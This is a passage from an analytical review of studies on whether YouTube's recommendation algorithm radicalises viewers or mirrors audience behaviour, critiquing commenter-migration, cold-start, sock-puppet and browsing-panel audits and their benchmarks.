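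Comparing ratios within each of the two right-hand columns is safer than comparing percentages across them, because a list's recommendations add up to 100%, while one person can comment on several groups in a year and count towards each. Channel recommendations between the alt-lite and the alt-right favoured the milder alt-lite by almost 13 to 1, and commenters' movements between the two favoured it by 3.6 to 1. By this benchmark, the system steered people away from the alt-right more strongly than their own habits did.

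The last two rows show a different kind of departure. Alt-right commenters were slightly more likely to reach the large media outlets than the alt-lite, yet alt-right channels' recommendations led to the alt-lite 32 times as often as to those outlets. The system may have been favouring ideological neighbours, but a ranking that divides shared viewers by the size of each candidate's audience would produce the same result. The video recommendations led to the media outlets more often than to the alt-lite (3.4% against 1.2%).

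Commenters are also an unusual part of the audience. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, note that Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views but only about ten thousand comments, and that people sometimes comment to provoke. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked 900 random comments and found only five that criticised the video, so trolling is probably a minor problem. Differences in how often audiences comment are a bigger problem. Their paper puts the alt-right's rate in 2018 at nearly one comment for every five views, though the yearly totals in its appendix imply about one in 39, compared with one in 219 for the media outlets. On either figure, alt-right videos drew far more comments per view than media videos, so people who moved towards the alt-right were easier to detect than people who moved towards the media. The 12.5% in the table may therefore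 be too high as an estimate of viewing.

The machine-learning YouTuber Yannic Kilcher suggested that people could have reached the alt-right by moving around the site at random, since random movement out of large groups will bring some people into a small one. Horta Ribeiro replied that most newcomers would then have come from the media outlets, the biggest group. About 40% of alt-right commenters in 2018 had earlier commented only on alt-lite or IDW channels, and no more than 6% had come from the media outlets.

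This reply is weaker than it looks, because the media outlets had the most views but not the most commenters. In 2017, about 700,000 people commented only on the media outlets, and 1.25 million only on the alt-lite or the IDW. The rates still support Horta Ribeiro and show that the movement was real and not random. About 12% of the alt-lite or IDW group who commented again reached the alt-right in 2018, compared with only 3.6% of the media group.

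The cause of the migration remains open. Horta Ribeiro writes that the paper has very strong evidence of migration but no strong evidence that the recommender caused it, and mentions the groups' demographics and messages as other possible causes. The recommendations were also collected in mid-2019, after most of the migration had taken place under versions of the recommender that nobody had recorded.

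### A net flow towards mainstream media

A few months later, Ledwich and Zaitsev reached a conclusion that seemed to contradict the radicalisation account altogether. They studied 816 channels, most with more than 10,000 subscribers and all with at least 30% political or cultural content, and collected the recommendations daily as an anonymous visitor. Three people labelled the channels, which fell into 14 groups, including "Partisan Left" (such as CNN and The Young Turks), "Partisan Right" (such as Fox News), "Center/Left MSM" (other mainstream media), "Conspiracy" and "White Identitarian".

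A recommendation beside a popular video reaches more people than one beside an obscure video. To allow for this, Ledwich and Zaitsev estimated impressions, the number of times viewers saw each recommendation:

impressions from A to B = (share of A's recommendations that lead to B) × (A's views) × 10

The 10 is the number of top recommendations counted for each video. The net flow between two groups is the impressions in one direction minus the impressions in the other.

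By this measure, nearly all net flows of impressions went towards large media. Conspiracy channels sent Partisan Right channels about 5.5 million more impressions a day than they received in return. Left-wing "social justice" channels lost a net 5.9 million to the Partisan Left and 5.2 million to the Center/Left MSM. Fox News alone received more than half of the recommendations that led to the Partisan Right. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content and favours mainstream outlets, with a slant to the left or centre.

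Mainstream outlets are also much bigger, so it is worth checking whether size alone could produce the flow. Suppose all the channels together get 100 million views a day, a mainstream group gets 20 million of them and a fringe group gets 1 million. If recommendations are proportional to views, 1% of the mainstream group's 200 million impressions go to the fringe, which is 2 million. Meanwhile 20% of the fringe group's 10 million impressions go to the mainstream, which is also 2 million. The net flow is zero, and it would be zero for groups of any size, because both flows equal

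10 × (A's views) × (B's views) ÷ (total views)

Recommendations that exactly matched co-viewing would also cancel out, as long as each group's total co-viewing was proportional to its views, because the number of times people watched A and B together is the same whichever group you start from. A net flow of millions therefore means the recommendations did more than reproduce audience sizes or simple co-viewing counts.

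Channel size could still explain the flow indirectly, because a short list ranked by shared viewers favours large channels, as the earlier examples showed. The flow could also follow viewing order, if people tend to go from small channels to large ones. Or YouTube could be deliberately promoting sources it classes as authoritative.

Roth and colleagues provide some evidence against a general tendency for recommendations to favour what is already popular. In their anonymous crawl, which started from a mix of popular and political videos, recommendations tended to lead to videos with view counts similar to that of the video being watched, rather than to the most-viewed ones. If this were true across the site, the flow that Ledwich and Zaitsev found would need an explanation specific to news and politics, and deliberate promotion would be a good candidate. But Roth and colleagues measured the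 views of videos, not channels, and a large news channel has many little-viewed videos. Ledwich and Zaitsev compared mainstream outlets with independent creators only as whole groups. A more decisive test would compare outlets and creators of the same size with similar audiences.

The leftward slant is even harder to interpret. Independent creators on both the left and the right lost impressions, and Partisan Right channels were among the main beneficiaries. Ledwich and Zaitsev suggest that Fox News gained so much because the right has few other mainstream outlets, while several outlets on the left and centre share the benefit. A system that favoured mainstream outlets regardless of politics would then appear to favour the left. Their labels add to this effect by grouping centrist and left-leaning mainstream media together.

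In a later online exchange (*All of mark_ledwich's Comments + Replies*), Ledwich defended the conclusion by comparing YouTube with a "view-neutral" system, which recommends videos in proportion to their views. Ledwich also considered a case in which YouTube radicalises people more than a site without recommendations would, but only because users click on radical videos whenever they appear. Ledwich would attribute this to user demand, but it would count as amplification if the benchmark were a site without recommendations, so the dispute is partly about which benchmark to use.

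### What an empty history leaves out, and what it leaves in

The main objection to Ledwich and Zaitsev's study was that it included no real viewers. In *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, McCann rewrote their abstract to state what the data supported, which was that YouTube directs *new and anonymous* viewers away from extremist content. Ledwich and Zaitsev had argued that logged-in viewers were unlikely to get drastically different recommendations, and cited a Google paper on the ranking system. McCann replied that the same paper describes using each viewer's watch history, and that the purpose of a recommender is to tailor suggestions to the individual.

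The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar objection, according to Quartz's *It’s hard to know if YouTube’s algorithm promotes radicalization*, and called the study's premise flawed. Ledwich and Zaitsev answered that they had "real-world feedback" from conspiracy theorists who complained that YouTube was sending their traffic to Fox News. These complaints are anecdotal, but they come from people whose audiences had watch histories. Ledwich made a better point in an interview for CJR's *The YouTube ‘radicalization engine’ debate continues* (2020), where he said that much of the research others cite in support of the radicalisation theory also uses anonymous data. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their recommendation data. If the objection rules out Ledwich and Zaitsev's reassuring conclusion, it also rules out alarming conclusions drawn from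 the 23% and the 4%.

The impressions formula has the same weakness. It multiplies the anonymous visitor's recommendations by each video's views, but many of those views came from people with watch histories, who may have seen quite different recommendations. Impressions therefore estimate what real viewers would have seen if YouTube had ignored their watch histories.

An empty watch history does not remove the influence of audience behaviour on recommendations, which matters more than these criticisms for the question of mirroring or amplification. The system has no preferences to use for an anonymous visitor, but it was still trained on what other people watched. Roth and colleagues call the resulting lists the "mean field" of YouTube recommendations, and say that they most likely depend on behaviour accumulated over an unknown pool of users and an unknown period. Consistent with this,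 they found that the more views a starting video had, the fewer distinct videos were reachable within three steps of recommendations. They suggest that the system had learned more about what was related to heavily viewed videos and so had narrowed its suggestions.

An anonymous crawl removes confounding by the visitor's preferences but not the influence of the audience's. If people who watch A tend to like B, a visitor with no watch history who opens A will see B. Brookings' *How YouTube helps form homogeneous online communities* argues that the recommendation system can learn to promote extremist content even without personalisation. That is a good reason to study anonymous recommendations, but the system may have learned to do this from its audience.

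### The 2022 French presidential campaign

Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, make the strongest recent claim for the cold-start method, that it isolates the algorithm's "structural baseline" independently of user preferences. Their audit ran sock puppets (automated browsers that imitate viewers) from 17 January to 10 April 2022, the day of the first round of the French presidential election.

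Each session began in a fresh browser on the National News page of YouTube in France. The bot picked a video at random, watched it for about five minutes and then let autoplay choose four more, while a script saved about 20 sidebar recommendations at each step. In more than 12,000 sessions, the bot watched about 59,000 videos and the script saved about 1.31 million recommendations.

Figeac and colleagues sorted the recommended sources into television, radio, press, online news and "YouTube-native" creators, a category that included politicians' channels. Between the first and fifth steps, recommendations of the four kinds of news outlet fell by 28.6%, from about 210,000 to 150,000, while YouTube-native recommendations rose by 27.5%, from 51,000 to 65,000. The researchers interpret this as the system progressively sidelining journalism.

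The decline may have a simpler explanation. The sessions all started on a news page, where established outlets are probably more common than on the rest of the site, and autoplay then led the bots away from that page. Even a recommender with no bias against journalism could have produced a decline by moving the bots towards YouTube's usual mix.

Among politicians' channels, the paper reports 444,116 recommendations for the far left and 150,927 for the far right, compared with 643 for the centre, 480 for the moderate left and 292 for the moderate right. The imbalance was already there at the first step, so following recommendations did not create it.

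The two large counts can't be right as they stand, because they total about 595,000 and are supposed to be part of the YouTube-native category, which has only about 303,000 recommendations in the paper's own models. Those models use about 88,000 recommendations for the far left, 15,000 for the far right and 334 for the centre. The extremes dominate in both sets of numbers, but the far left's lead over the far right is about three to one in the large counts and six to one in the models.

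The labelling also affects the size of the gap. The researchers labelled only the 1,000 most recommended of 55,697 sources. These account for 89.6% of all recommendations, which is enough to describe most of what the bots saw, but the method can undercount rare groups because a politician's channel had to be recommended often to get a label. Only two centrist channels and five on the moderate left made the list. The unlabelled sources produced about 136,000 recommendations. If 1% of those led to centrist politicians, the centre's total would triple. It would still be tiny beside the extremes, but the ratio of almost 700 to one between the far left and the centre is too sensitive to the labelling to mean much.

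The paper gave political labels only to the channels of politicians with a clear party affiliation. A recommended interview with a centrist minister on a television channel counted as television. The figures therefore compare how often YouTube recommended politicians' own channels, not how much centrist or extreme politics the bots saw. Politicians such as Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whom the paper classes as far left, had built large followings on YouTube. Others may have relied on television and uploaded little.

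An empty watch history doesn't remove the influence of other viewers. If many people who watched French news on YouTube during the campaign also watched Mélenchon, the system would have learned to recommend Mélenchon to visitors with no history who opened a news video. This applies even to the first recommendations, which depend on the opening video and on the people who had watched it. The audit shows that the bots' own histories did not cause the imbalance, but the preferences of the French audience could have.

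Figeac and colleagues also concede that, because they collected only recommendations, they can't determine whether the imbalance reflects, transforms or amplifies the political and journalistic content available on YouTube. This limitation is hard to reconcile with their description of the result as "structural bias". They would have needed a benchmark such as uploads, views or co-viewing to distinguish mirroring from amplification, and the paper has none.

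The researchers also measured how strongly each video affected the next recommendations. After a far-left video, the odds of a far-left recommendation were about 7.5 times higher than the model's baseline, and after a far-right video the odds of a far-right recommendation were about 14 times higher. The multiple for the centre was over 5,000, probably because there were only two centrist channels. Centrist recommendations were almost non-existent elsewhere, so a channel that mostly led to its own videos would be enough to produce that figure. Figeac and colleagues warn that the small number of channels may have inflated the estimates for the centre and the moderate left.

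### Comparing conspiracy videos with other topics

It is hard to tell from audits of political channels what a recommendation graph would normally look like. Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes* by comparing topics, using 154,311 recommendation links between 15,455 videos on 40 topics in four categories: news, science, conspiracy and non-controversial subjects. They reasoned that if the algorithm creates rabbit holes, the networks around conspiracy videos should be more modular than the others, splitting into clusters with few links between them. These networks should also be less centralised, with links spread across many videos instead of concentrated on a few, and denser, with many links between videos on the same topic.

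On two of these points, the results were the opposite. The conspiracy networks were small, sparse and centralised, so a viewer who followed recommendations from a conspiracy video would have found relatively few links to others on the same topic. The videos' low view counts and the networks' small size explained part of the difference in density.

The comparison helps because any effect the recommender has on every topic should appear in all four categories. If political networks look tightly clustered, for instance, an auditor can check whether cookery networks do too. But the comparison separates the algorithm's effect from the audience's only if people watch in a similar way across topics. Conspiracy fans might watch more videos in a row than science fans, or find more of them through links on other sites. YouTube also treats the topics differently, since it demotes borderline videos.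 The sparse networks could therefore come from weak co-viewing or from deliberate demotion, and an auditor can't tell which from the number of links alone.

Keijzer and colleagues also tested whether emotional tone affected how often YouTube recommended a video. Conspiracy videos, like news videos, were negative on average, but view count predicted recommendations and tone did not. This counts against the idea that YouTube favours videos because they are negative. The link with view count could arise because YouTube recommends videos that are already popular, or because videos often get more views once YouTube recommends them.

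## Automated accounts trained on partisan videos

Many auditors have answered the objection about empty watch histories by giving their automated viewers a history. They set up an account or a fresh browser and train it by playing videos whose politics they know. Then they record what YouTube recommends on the homepage or beside a chosen video. Some also play the top recommendation, then the top recommendation beside that video, and so on.

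Training lets researchers control what each automated account has watched. Real people with right-leaning and left-leaning histories also differ in age, location, searches and other ways that could affect what YouTube recommends. Automated accounts can be alike in everything except the videos they have played. If two groups of them get recommendations that differ by more than chance would explain, the videos caused the difference. A cold-start audit, which uses accounts with no watch history, can't measure this effect.

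However, YouTube still uses what it has learned from other viewers to choose suggestions for a trained account, as it does for an account with no history. Those suggestions may therefore simply reflect audience behaviour.

### An audit that found a lean to the left

Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, created 360 Google accounts, each with its own phone number, and ran them on 36 identical phones with US internet addresses. They assigned 60 accounts to each of six groups: Far Left, Left, Centre, Anti-Woke, Right and Far Right. (Anti-Woke includes popular podcasts such as Joe Rogan's.)

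Before any training, the researchers recorded the top 20 homepage recommendations for 272 of the accounts. YouTube made the other 88 watch a video first. Only 3% of the recommendations were in YouTube's "News & Politics" category. Of those, 51% came from the Centre, 42% from the Left, 6% from the Right and 1% from the Far Left. This is a small sample, because 3% of the 5,440 recommendations is about 160, and the Right's 6% is about ten.

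A more recent audit also found that accounts without a political history see little politics. *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, trained three accounts on cryptocurrency, Minecraft or stand-up comedy. News and politics made up 3% to 8% of their recommendations over two weeks. ISD saw no ideological bias in these recommendations, but it based this on the range of outlets that appeared and published no count for each side.

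After the baseline, Ibrahim and colleagues ran three stages of 30 videos each and recorded the homepage after every video. The accounts received 120,880 distinct recommended videos in all.

In the first stage, each account watched videos from its own group, and its homepage adapted quickly. After one video, 78% of labelled recommendations matched the account's group for the Left, 70% for Anti-Woke, 50% for the Far Right and 43% for the Far Left. Accounts at the extremes also received milder videos from their own side, while Left and Right accounts received almost nothing from the extremes.

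In the second stage, the researchers switched accounts to a different group. They counted how many videos it took for the new group's share of recommendations to overtake the old group's and stay ahead.

| Switch | Videos needed | Opposite switch | Videos needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far Left to Far Right | 29 | Far Right to Far Left | 2 |
| Left to Right | more than 30 | Right to Left | 1 |
| Left to Far Left | 27 | Far Left to Left | 2 |

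Each figure is an average over about ten accounts. Far Right accounts needed only 1.2 videos on average to switch, whichever political leaning they were switching to. In the third stage, the accounts played the top video on the homepage. They moved most often towards the Centre, then the Left, and least often towards the two extremes.

Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that YouTube pulls users away from both extremes, but more strongly from the Far Right. They repeated the test on the two extreme groups six months later and found the same imbalance, so one month's news is unlikely to explain it.

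The channel labels may explain part of the quick move from Right to Left. The study used channel lists that classed late-night talk shows as Left, and accounts trained on Left videos received a lot of comedy and entertainment. An account that "switched to the Left" after one video may partly have switched from politics to comedy, which has a broad audience.

### Whether the supply of videos explains the lean

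YouTube might recommend more left-leaning videos simply because there are more of them. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the recommendations with a pool of 11.5 million labelled videos. For the new accounts they used a chi-squared test:

χ² = sum over groups of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

The observed number is how many recommendations a group received, and the expected number is how many it would have received if YouTube had drawn videos at random from the pool. The larger the total, the harder it is to attribute the difference to chance. By this test, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. However, the test treats every recommendation as an independent draw. If one popular news clip appeared on dozens of the new homepages, the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

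For the trained accounts they used the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are. If a group makes up a share *p* of the recommendations and a share *q* of the pool, then

distance = −ln(sum over groups of √(*p* × *q*))

The distance is zero when the two sets are identical. In an invented example, the pool is 40% left, 45% centre and 15% right. YouTube personalises two accounts equally, so that each gets 80% from its own side, 15% from the centre and 5% from the other side. The left account's distance from the pool is 0.09 and the right account's is 0.29, because the pool already leans left. So if supply alone explained the lean, left-trained accounts should have been closer to the pool than right-trained ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found that they were not closer, and that Left and Far Left accounts received more from their own group than the pool would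 explain.

By the supply benchmark, YouTube amplified the left. The views benchmark is less clear. The Left had the most views, but new accounts received more recommendations from the Centre, which had the most videos in the pool, than from the Left. The Left's share of their recommendations may even have been smaller than its share of views. The result for the extremes is harder to attribute to supply or views, because the Far Right had more of both than the Far Left.

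Neither comparison rules out co-viewing. For example, people who watch far-left videos might spend 60% of their other political viewing on the far left, while people who watch far-right videos might spend only 30% on the far right and most of the rest on large conservative channels. A recommender that copied these habits exactly would show far-left accounts twice the share of far-left videos that it showed far-right accounts of far-right videos, even if the far right had uploaded more videos and drawn more views. An auditor who compared the recommendations with the supply of videos would report a strong pull away from the far right. Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't check for this because they had no data on what else the real audiences of the training videos watch.

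*Empire Amplifier*, an audit in Kyrgyzstan that didn't concern party politics, found that accounts trained on Kyrgyz-language cartoons tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts did. The recommendations clearly didn't match the language of the training videos, but they may still have reflected what the audience watches, if most children who watch Kyrgyz cartoons also watch many Russian ones.

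It may not be clear which audience to compare political accounts with. Ibrahim and colleagues drew each account's videos at random from a whole group, with popular videos more likely to be chosen. Real viewers tend to return to a few favourite channels, and they watch plenty besides politics. Hardly anyone may have a history that looks like a random sample of 30 far-right videos, so the system may have to extrapolate from people with different habits.

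The pool is also a doubtful measure of supply. It combines the channel lists of Ledwich and Zaitsev and of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, and both teams found some of their channels by following YouTube's recommendations. If YouTube favoured left-leaning channels, the teams would have found more of them, so the pool would lean left too and comparing recommendations with it would understate the favouritism. But Horta Ribeiro's list covers three right-wing groups and has no counterpart on the left, so the pool may contain too many right-wing videos, which would make YouTube seem to neglect the right. These errors work in opposite directions, and it isn't known which is larger.

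Ibrahim and colleagues tested one explanation based on YouTube's policies, that the system avoids misinformation and the right has more of it. They compared video titles and transcripts with 17,689 headlines that fact-checkers had rated false or unsupported. Even with the looser of two matching thresholds, only about 0.05% of videos matched, with little difference between groups. This is evidence against false headlines as the cause, but YouTube also demotes borderline videos and promotes authoritative sources. These policies cover much more than false headlines, and either could affect the far right more than the far left.

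### An audit that found a lean to the right

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues used 100,000 sock puppets in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). None had a Google account, so YouTube could recognise them only by cookies, small files stored in the browser. Each played 100 videos from one of five groups, ranging from very left to very right, for 30 seconds each.

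The political labels came from Twitter. For each video, the researchers looked at the people who had tweeted it and counted how many well-known partisan accounts those people followed on the left (*L*) and on the right (*R*). The video's slant is

slant = (*R* − *L*) ÷ (*R* + *L*)

which runs from −1 to +1. Videos below −0.6 count as very left and videos from +0.6 upwards as very right.

After training the accounts, the researchers recorded each one's homepage. They call a recommendation congenial if it matches the account's politics. Very-right accounts got more congenial recommendations than very-left accounts on every measure.

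| Homepage recommendations | Very-left accounts | Very-right accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Top video from own group | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| Top video from own side, including the milder group | 77.0% | 81.7% |
| First eight videos from own group | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| First eight videos from own side | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| Top video from the opposite side | 16.2% | 8.3% |

Centre accounts leaned right as well. Their top recommendation was right or very right 44% of the time and centrist 30% of the time.

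A smaller test is more informative about partisan asymmetry because it used a balanced history. Researchers trained just over 30 sock puppets on a mix of 40% very-left, 20% centre and 40% very-right videos, and the resulting homepages leaned heavily to the right. A system that copied its audience's viewing habits could still produce this result. If people who watch right-wing political videos tend to watch more of them, while those who watch left-wing ones tend to move on to other subjects, then an equal mix of the two predicts more right-wing than left-wing viewing.

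The researchers also trained accounts on a single channel, either MSNBC or Fox News. The top recommendation almost always matched the channel's politics, but only 23 of 184 recommendations for the MSNBC accounts came from MSNBC, and 21 of 176 for the Fox accounts came from Fox. YouTube had placed accounts on a political side from one channel's videos about equally well for both channels.

To produce a trail of recommendations, each sock puppet started from a randomly chosen seed video and followed the up-next recommendation 20 times. For very-right accounts, very-right videos were 1.37 times as common at step 20 as among the seeds. For very-left accounts, the share of very-left videos hardly changed.

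Haroon and colleagues describe this as congenial recommendations increasing deeper in the trail for right-leaning users, but the ratio was highest at the first step, at 1.7, and lower at the end. That looks more like YouTube correcting a random starting point towards the account's history than a gradual slide into partisan material. The videos also barely became more extreme. Among very-right videos, the average slant for very-right accounts went from 0.77 to 0.79, and the equivalent figure for very-left accounts went from −0.75 to −0.79.

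The researchers also counted recommendations to 4,150 channels they call problematic. The list includes conspiracy and white-nationalist channels, but also socialist channels and the Intellectual Dark Web. These channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and peaked at 2.5% at the tenth. Yet 36% of the automated accounts were recommended at least one, and the share ranged from 32% of left and centre accounts to 40% of very-right accounts. A small share of recommendations can reach many accounts because each account received roughly 80.

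The later decline may not be real. According to Haroon and colleagues, the lists used to label channels covered 37.9% of those recommended at the first step but only 21.6% at the last, so the count could have missed more of the problematic channels towards the end.

Very-right accounts received the largest share of problematic recommendations, about 1.4% of their total compared with 1.1% for very-left accounts. This is weak evidence of a partisan asymmetry because, as the researchers point out, most of the channels on the list of problematic channels lean right. A system that gave both sides more of their own material would produce the same gap.

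### How two careful audits reached opposite conclusions

The two studies appeared within four months of each other. Both trained accounts on partisan videos and recorded what YouTube recommended, but they differed in almost every other way.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Haroon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2022 to January 2023, with a partial repeat six months later | 2021 and 2022 |
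| Viewers | 360 logged-in accounts on phones | 100,000 browsers without accounts |
| Training | 30 videos per stage, popular ones more likely | 100 videos, 30 seconds each |
| Training sources | Channels from earlier audits, including talk shows | Politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists |
| Political label | Given to the channel by earlier researchers | Given to the video from the people who tweeted it |
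| Place | Top 20 on the homepage | First one and first eight on the homepage, and up next |
| Main measure | Comparison with a pool, and speed of switching groups | Share of congenial recommendations, and its change along a trail |
| Lean found | Left | Right |

The dates come partly from UC Davis' *YouTube Video Recommendations Lead to More Extremist Content for Right-Leaning Users*, a university article about the Haroon audit. YouTube may have changed its system between the two studies. Nobody ran both methods at the same time, so this explanation has been neither confirmed nor ruled out.

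The choice of labels could reverse a result even if the recommendations were identical. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, an early version of the Haroon audit, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) found that CNN's videos varied widely in slant, and that some of its pro-Trump clips counted as right. A method that labels whole channels would count the same clips as left. Video-level labels are more precise, but they describe who shared a video, which doesn't always match its politics. A clip that conservatives share to mock it would also count as right.

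Labels based on sharing also make it hard to separate a video's politics from its audience. If the same people tweet two videos, the method gives the videos a similar slant, and those people probably watch both. A recommender based on co-viewing would therefore appear to recommend politically congenial videos by this measure, even if it used no information about politics.

The studies also classify channels differently. Horta Ribeiro's list places Joe Rogan in the Intellectual Dark Web, so Haroon and colleagues would count a recommendation of his channel as problematic. Ibrahim and colleagues put his podcast in the Anti-Woke group, between Centre and Right.

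On their most similar measure, both audits found that accounts at the right-wing extreme were recommended more of their own side's material than accounts at the left-wing extreme. In Ibrahim's first stage, after one video, Far Right accounts received 50% of their labelled recommendations from their own group, compared with 43% for Far Left accounts. In Haroon's audit, the equivalent figures for the first eight homepage videos were 48% and 34%. Ibrahim's headline finding is the opposite because it is based on comparing such shares with the pool, in which the Far Right is larger than the Far Left, and on the speed of switching.

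The two teams' results do conflict on switching, however. The 2022 paper included an experiment much like Ibrahim's second stage. The team trained sock puppets on 100 left-leaning or right-leaning videos, then used software to choose up to 100 more that would balance the homepage. The software mostly picked videos from the opposite side. Among left-trained accounts, the share of left-leaning videos on the homepage fell from 51% to 37%. Among right-trained accounts, the share of right-leaning videos fell only from 45% to 42%, whereas Ibrahim's right-leaning accounts switched sides after one video.

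Before the balancing began, the left-trained accounts in this experiment had the more one-sided homepages, the reverse of the main finding in 2023. Other results also changed between the two versions of the Haroon audit. In the early version, very-left videos for the most left-leaning accounts were 1.32 times as common at the end of the trail as at the start, and very-right videos for the most right-leaning accounts were 1.37 times as common. The final version kept the 1.37 but showed almost no rise on the left. In the early version, the evidence of right-wing bias was also "only suggestive", and centre accounts saw more left-leaning than right-leaning videos along the trail. Both versions report exactly the same number of videos watched, so the data collection seems to have been the same, and the changes probably come from how the researchers labelled and analysed the data. If so, the left-right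 asymmetry depends heavily on the analysis and is weak evidence about the recommender.

### What tests of audit methods have found

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, tested design choices by running matched sock puppets simultaneously and changing one setting at a time. They checked whether recommendations differed more between settings than among identical runs, because even identical sock puppets get somewhat different suggestions. An audit with a single account on each side can't measure this variation. ISD's *Pulling Back the Curtain Mommy Vlogger Personas* (2024), for instance, found a stark difference in how often a left-leaning and a right-leaning account were recommended their own news source, but two accounts are too few to show that politics caused it.

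Chandio and colleagues trained automated accounts on 32 videos, either obscure fringe ones or popular ones on the same topics, and then followed recommendations from one obscure or one popular starting video. Changing the starting video shifted the average popularity of the recommendations by 1.5 or 2.9 million views, depending on the training. Changing all 32 training videos shifted the average by 0.8 or 1.8 million, depending on the starting video. They call this a recency bias because the latest video can outweigh a long viewing history.

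Recency bias could explain why many of Ibrahim's accounts switched groups after one or two videos, but not why accounts trained on the Left resisted switching to the Right for 30 videos. Some other difference between the groups must matter as well. In Haroon's audit, recency bias would make the trails depend heavily on the seed videos, which the researchers chose.

Recommendations also changed a lot with depth. Those beside the seed video averaged 13.7 million views, while those at the tenth step averaged 6.0 million and came from fewer channels. Results from the same audit can therefore differ between the first page and the end of a trail.

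Account type and watch time, which differed between Ibrahim's and Haroon's audits, had no significant effect in these tests. Sock puppets with Google accounts received recommendations similar to those of sock puppets with only cookies, and playing 10% of each video worked about as well as playing all of it. Chandio and colleagues nonetheless list both, along with the choice of seed, as possible reasons why the two audits disagree, though their own results point mainly to the seed. But they measured popularity, variety of channels and similarity of topics, not politics, and ran each setting only a few times, so they could have missed a modest political effect of logging in.

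Work on TikTok suggests that the choice of measure can matter just as much. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies and found that changing only the evaluation metric could produce completely different results. The researchers also requested the data TikTok held on their accounts, which suggested that the recommender ignored their likes and follows in some set-ups. An auditor may therefore believe that an account has a strong political history when the platform has recorded only part of it.

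### Browsing outside YouTube

Sock puppets also lack most of the history that Google may hold on a real person. Many news sites use Google services that report visits to the company, and Google's privacy policy allows it to use this data to personalise its products. If YouTube uses this information, the news sites a person visits could affect their recommendations before they have watched any political videos.

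Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, designed an audit to test how tracking on other websites affects YouTube. Each sock puppet watches one sports video and then, except in a control group, visits 20 news articles a day for five days. The articles come from extreme-left, left, right or extreme-right outlets, or from a collection that fact-checkers had tagged as misinformation. Half of the test runs in Chrome, which allows tracking by default, and half in Brave, which blocks it.

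So far the team has published only a preliminary result on misinformation, from 100 sock puppets. In Chrome, recommended videos became more similar to known false claims after the browsing, by 0.0134 on a scale where 1 means identical. There was no such increase in Brave. The effect is very small, and the paper gives no margin of error. The team has no results yet on whether reading left-wing or right-wing news changes the political balance of recommendations.

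If it does, audits that train accounts only on YouTube videos would underestimate how closely recommendations follow real people's politics. In studies of real viewers, two people with identical watch histories could get different recommendations for reasons that don't appear in their YouTube records.

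## Records of what real people watch

Automated accounts can record what YouTube recommends, but they have no preferences. To study what people choose to watch, researchers recruit volunteers and record their browsing.

In a browsing panel, software logs the address of every page a volunteer opens. Each YouTube video has its own address, so researchers can tell which videos someone watched, in what order, and which page the person came from. To see which other videos YouTube offered, they also need a browser extension, a small program that can save a copy of the page, including the sidebar. Neither method shows what the person would have watched without recommendations.

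### Four years of browsing in a US panel

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analysed the browsing of 309,813 Americans who opened 21.4 million YouTube videos on desktop computers between 2016 and 2019. The researchers combined the channel lists of Ledwich and Zaitsev and of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues into a list of 974 political channels in six categories: far left, left, centre, anti-woke, right and far right. The anti-woke category consists mostly of the Intellectual Dark Web and other critics of progressive social justice movements. About 20% of the videos were no longer available, so the team trained a model to estimate their politics, partly from what people watched before and after them.

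For each month, the researchers calculated how each person divided their political viewing among the six categories, then grouped people with similar habits. This produced six audience clusters, each dominated by one category. More than 70% of people got at least 80% of their political viewing from a single category. Such clusters could arise because people with different tastes watch different things, or because the recommender gives each person more of what they already watch.

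The far-right cluster contained about 0.05% of users, compared with 0.63% for the left, and it shrank slightly after late 2016. But far-right videos' share of all watch time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, while the share for anti-woke videos rose from 0.31% to 1.02%.

Most people stayed in the same cluster from one month to the next. About 6% of the far-right cluster moved to the anti-woke cluster, while 2% of the anti-woke cluster moved the other way. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that anti-woke channels were not a gateway to the far right, and that they drew more people from the far right than from any other cluster. As with the commenters in the earlier study, the second conclusion depends on whether we compare rates or numbers of people. Only 2% of the left cluster moved to the anti-woke cluster each month, but the left cluster was over 12 times as large as the far-right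 one, so it probably supplied about four times as many people.

### Three tests of the recommender's role

Hosseinmardi and colleagues reasoned that if recommendations were driving people to far-right videos, people would consume more far-right material on YouTube than elsewhere, usually reach far-right videos from other YouTube videos, and watch more of them as a session went on.

To study browsing outside YouTube, the team calculated a risk ratio for each cluster:

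risk ratio = (chance that a member of the cluster visits far-right websites) ÷ (chance that an average YouTube user does)

The ratio was about 3 for the far-right cluster and 2.2 for the anti-woke cluster. The tastes of people in both clusters extended beyond YouTube, as the mirroring account predicts. But the ratio compares different people, not the same people's consumption on and off YouTube, so it doesn't test whether they consumed more far-right material on the site than off it. It also doesn't show whether their interest began on YouTube, because someone who discovered far-right politics there and then started reading far-right websites would raise the ratio too.

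The researchers next looked at the page each person had open immediately before a video.

| Category of video | Another video | YouTube homepage | Search | External website | Channel page or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 28% | 9% | 10% | 48% | 6% |
| Left | 40% | 11% | 10% | 34% | 5% |
| Centre | 32% | 9% | 14% | 40% | 5% |
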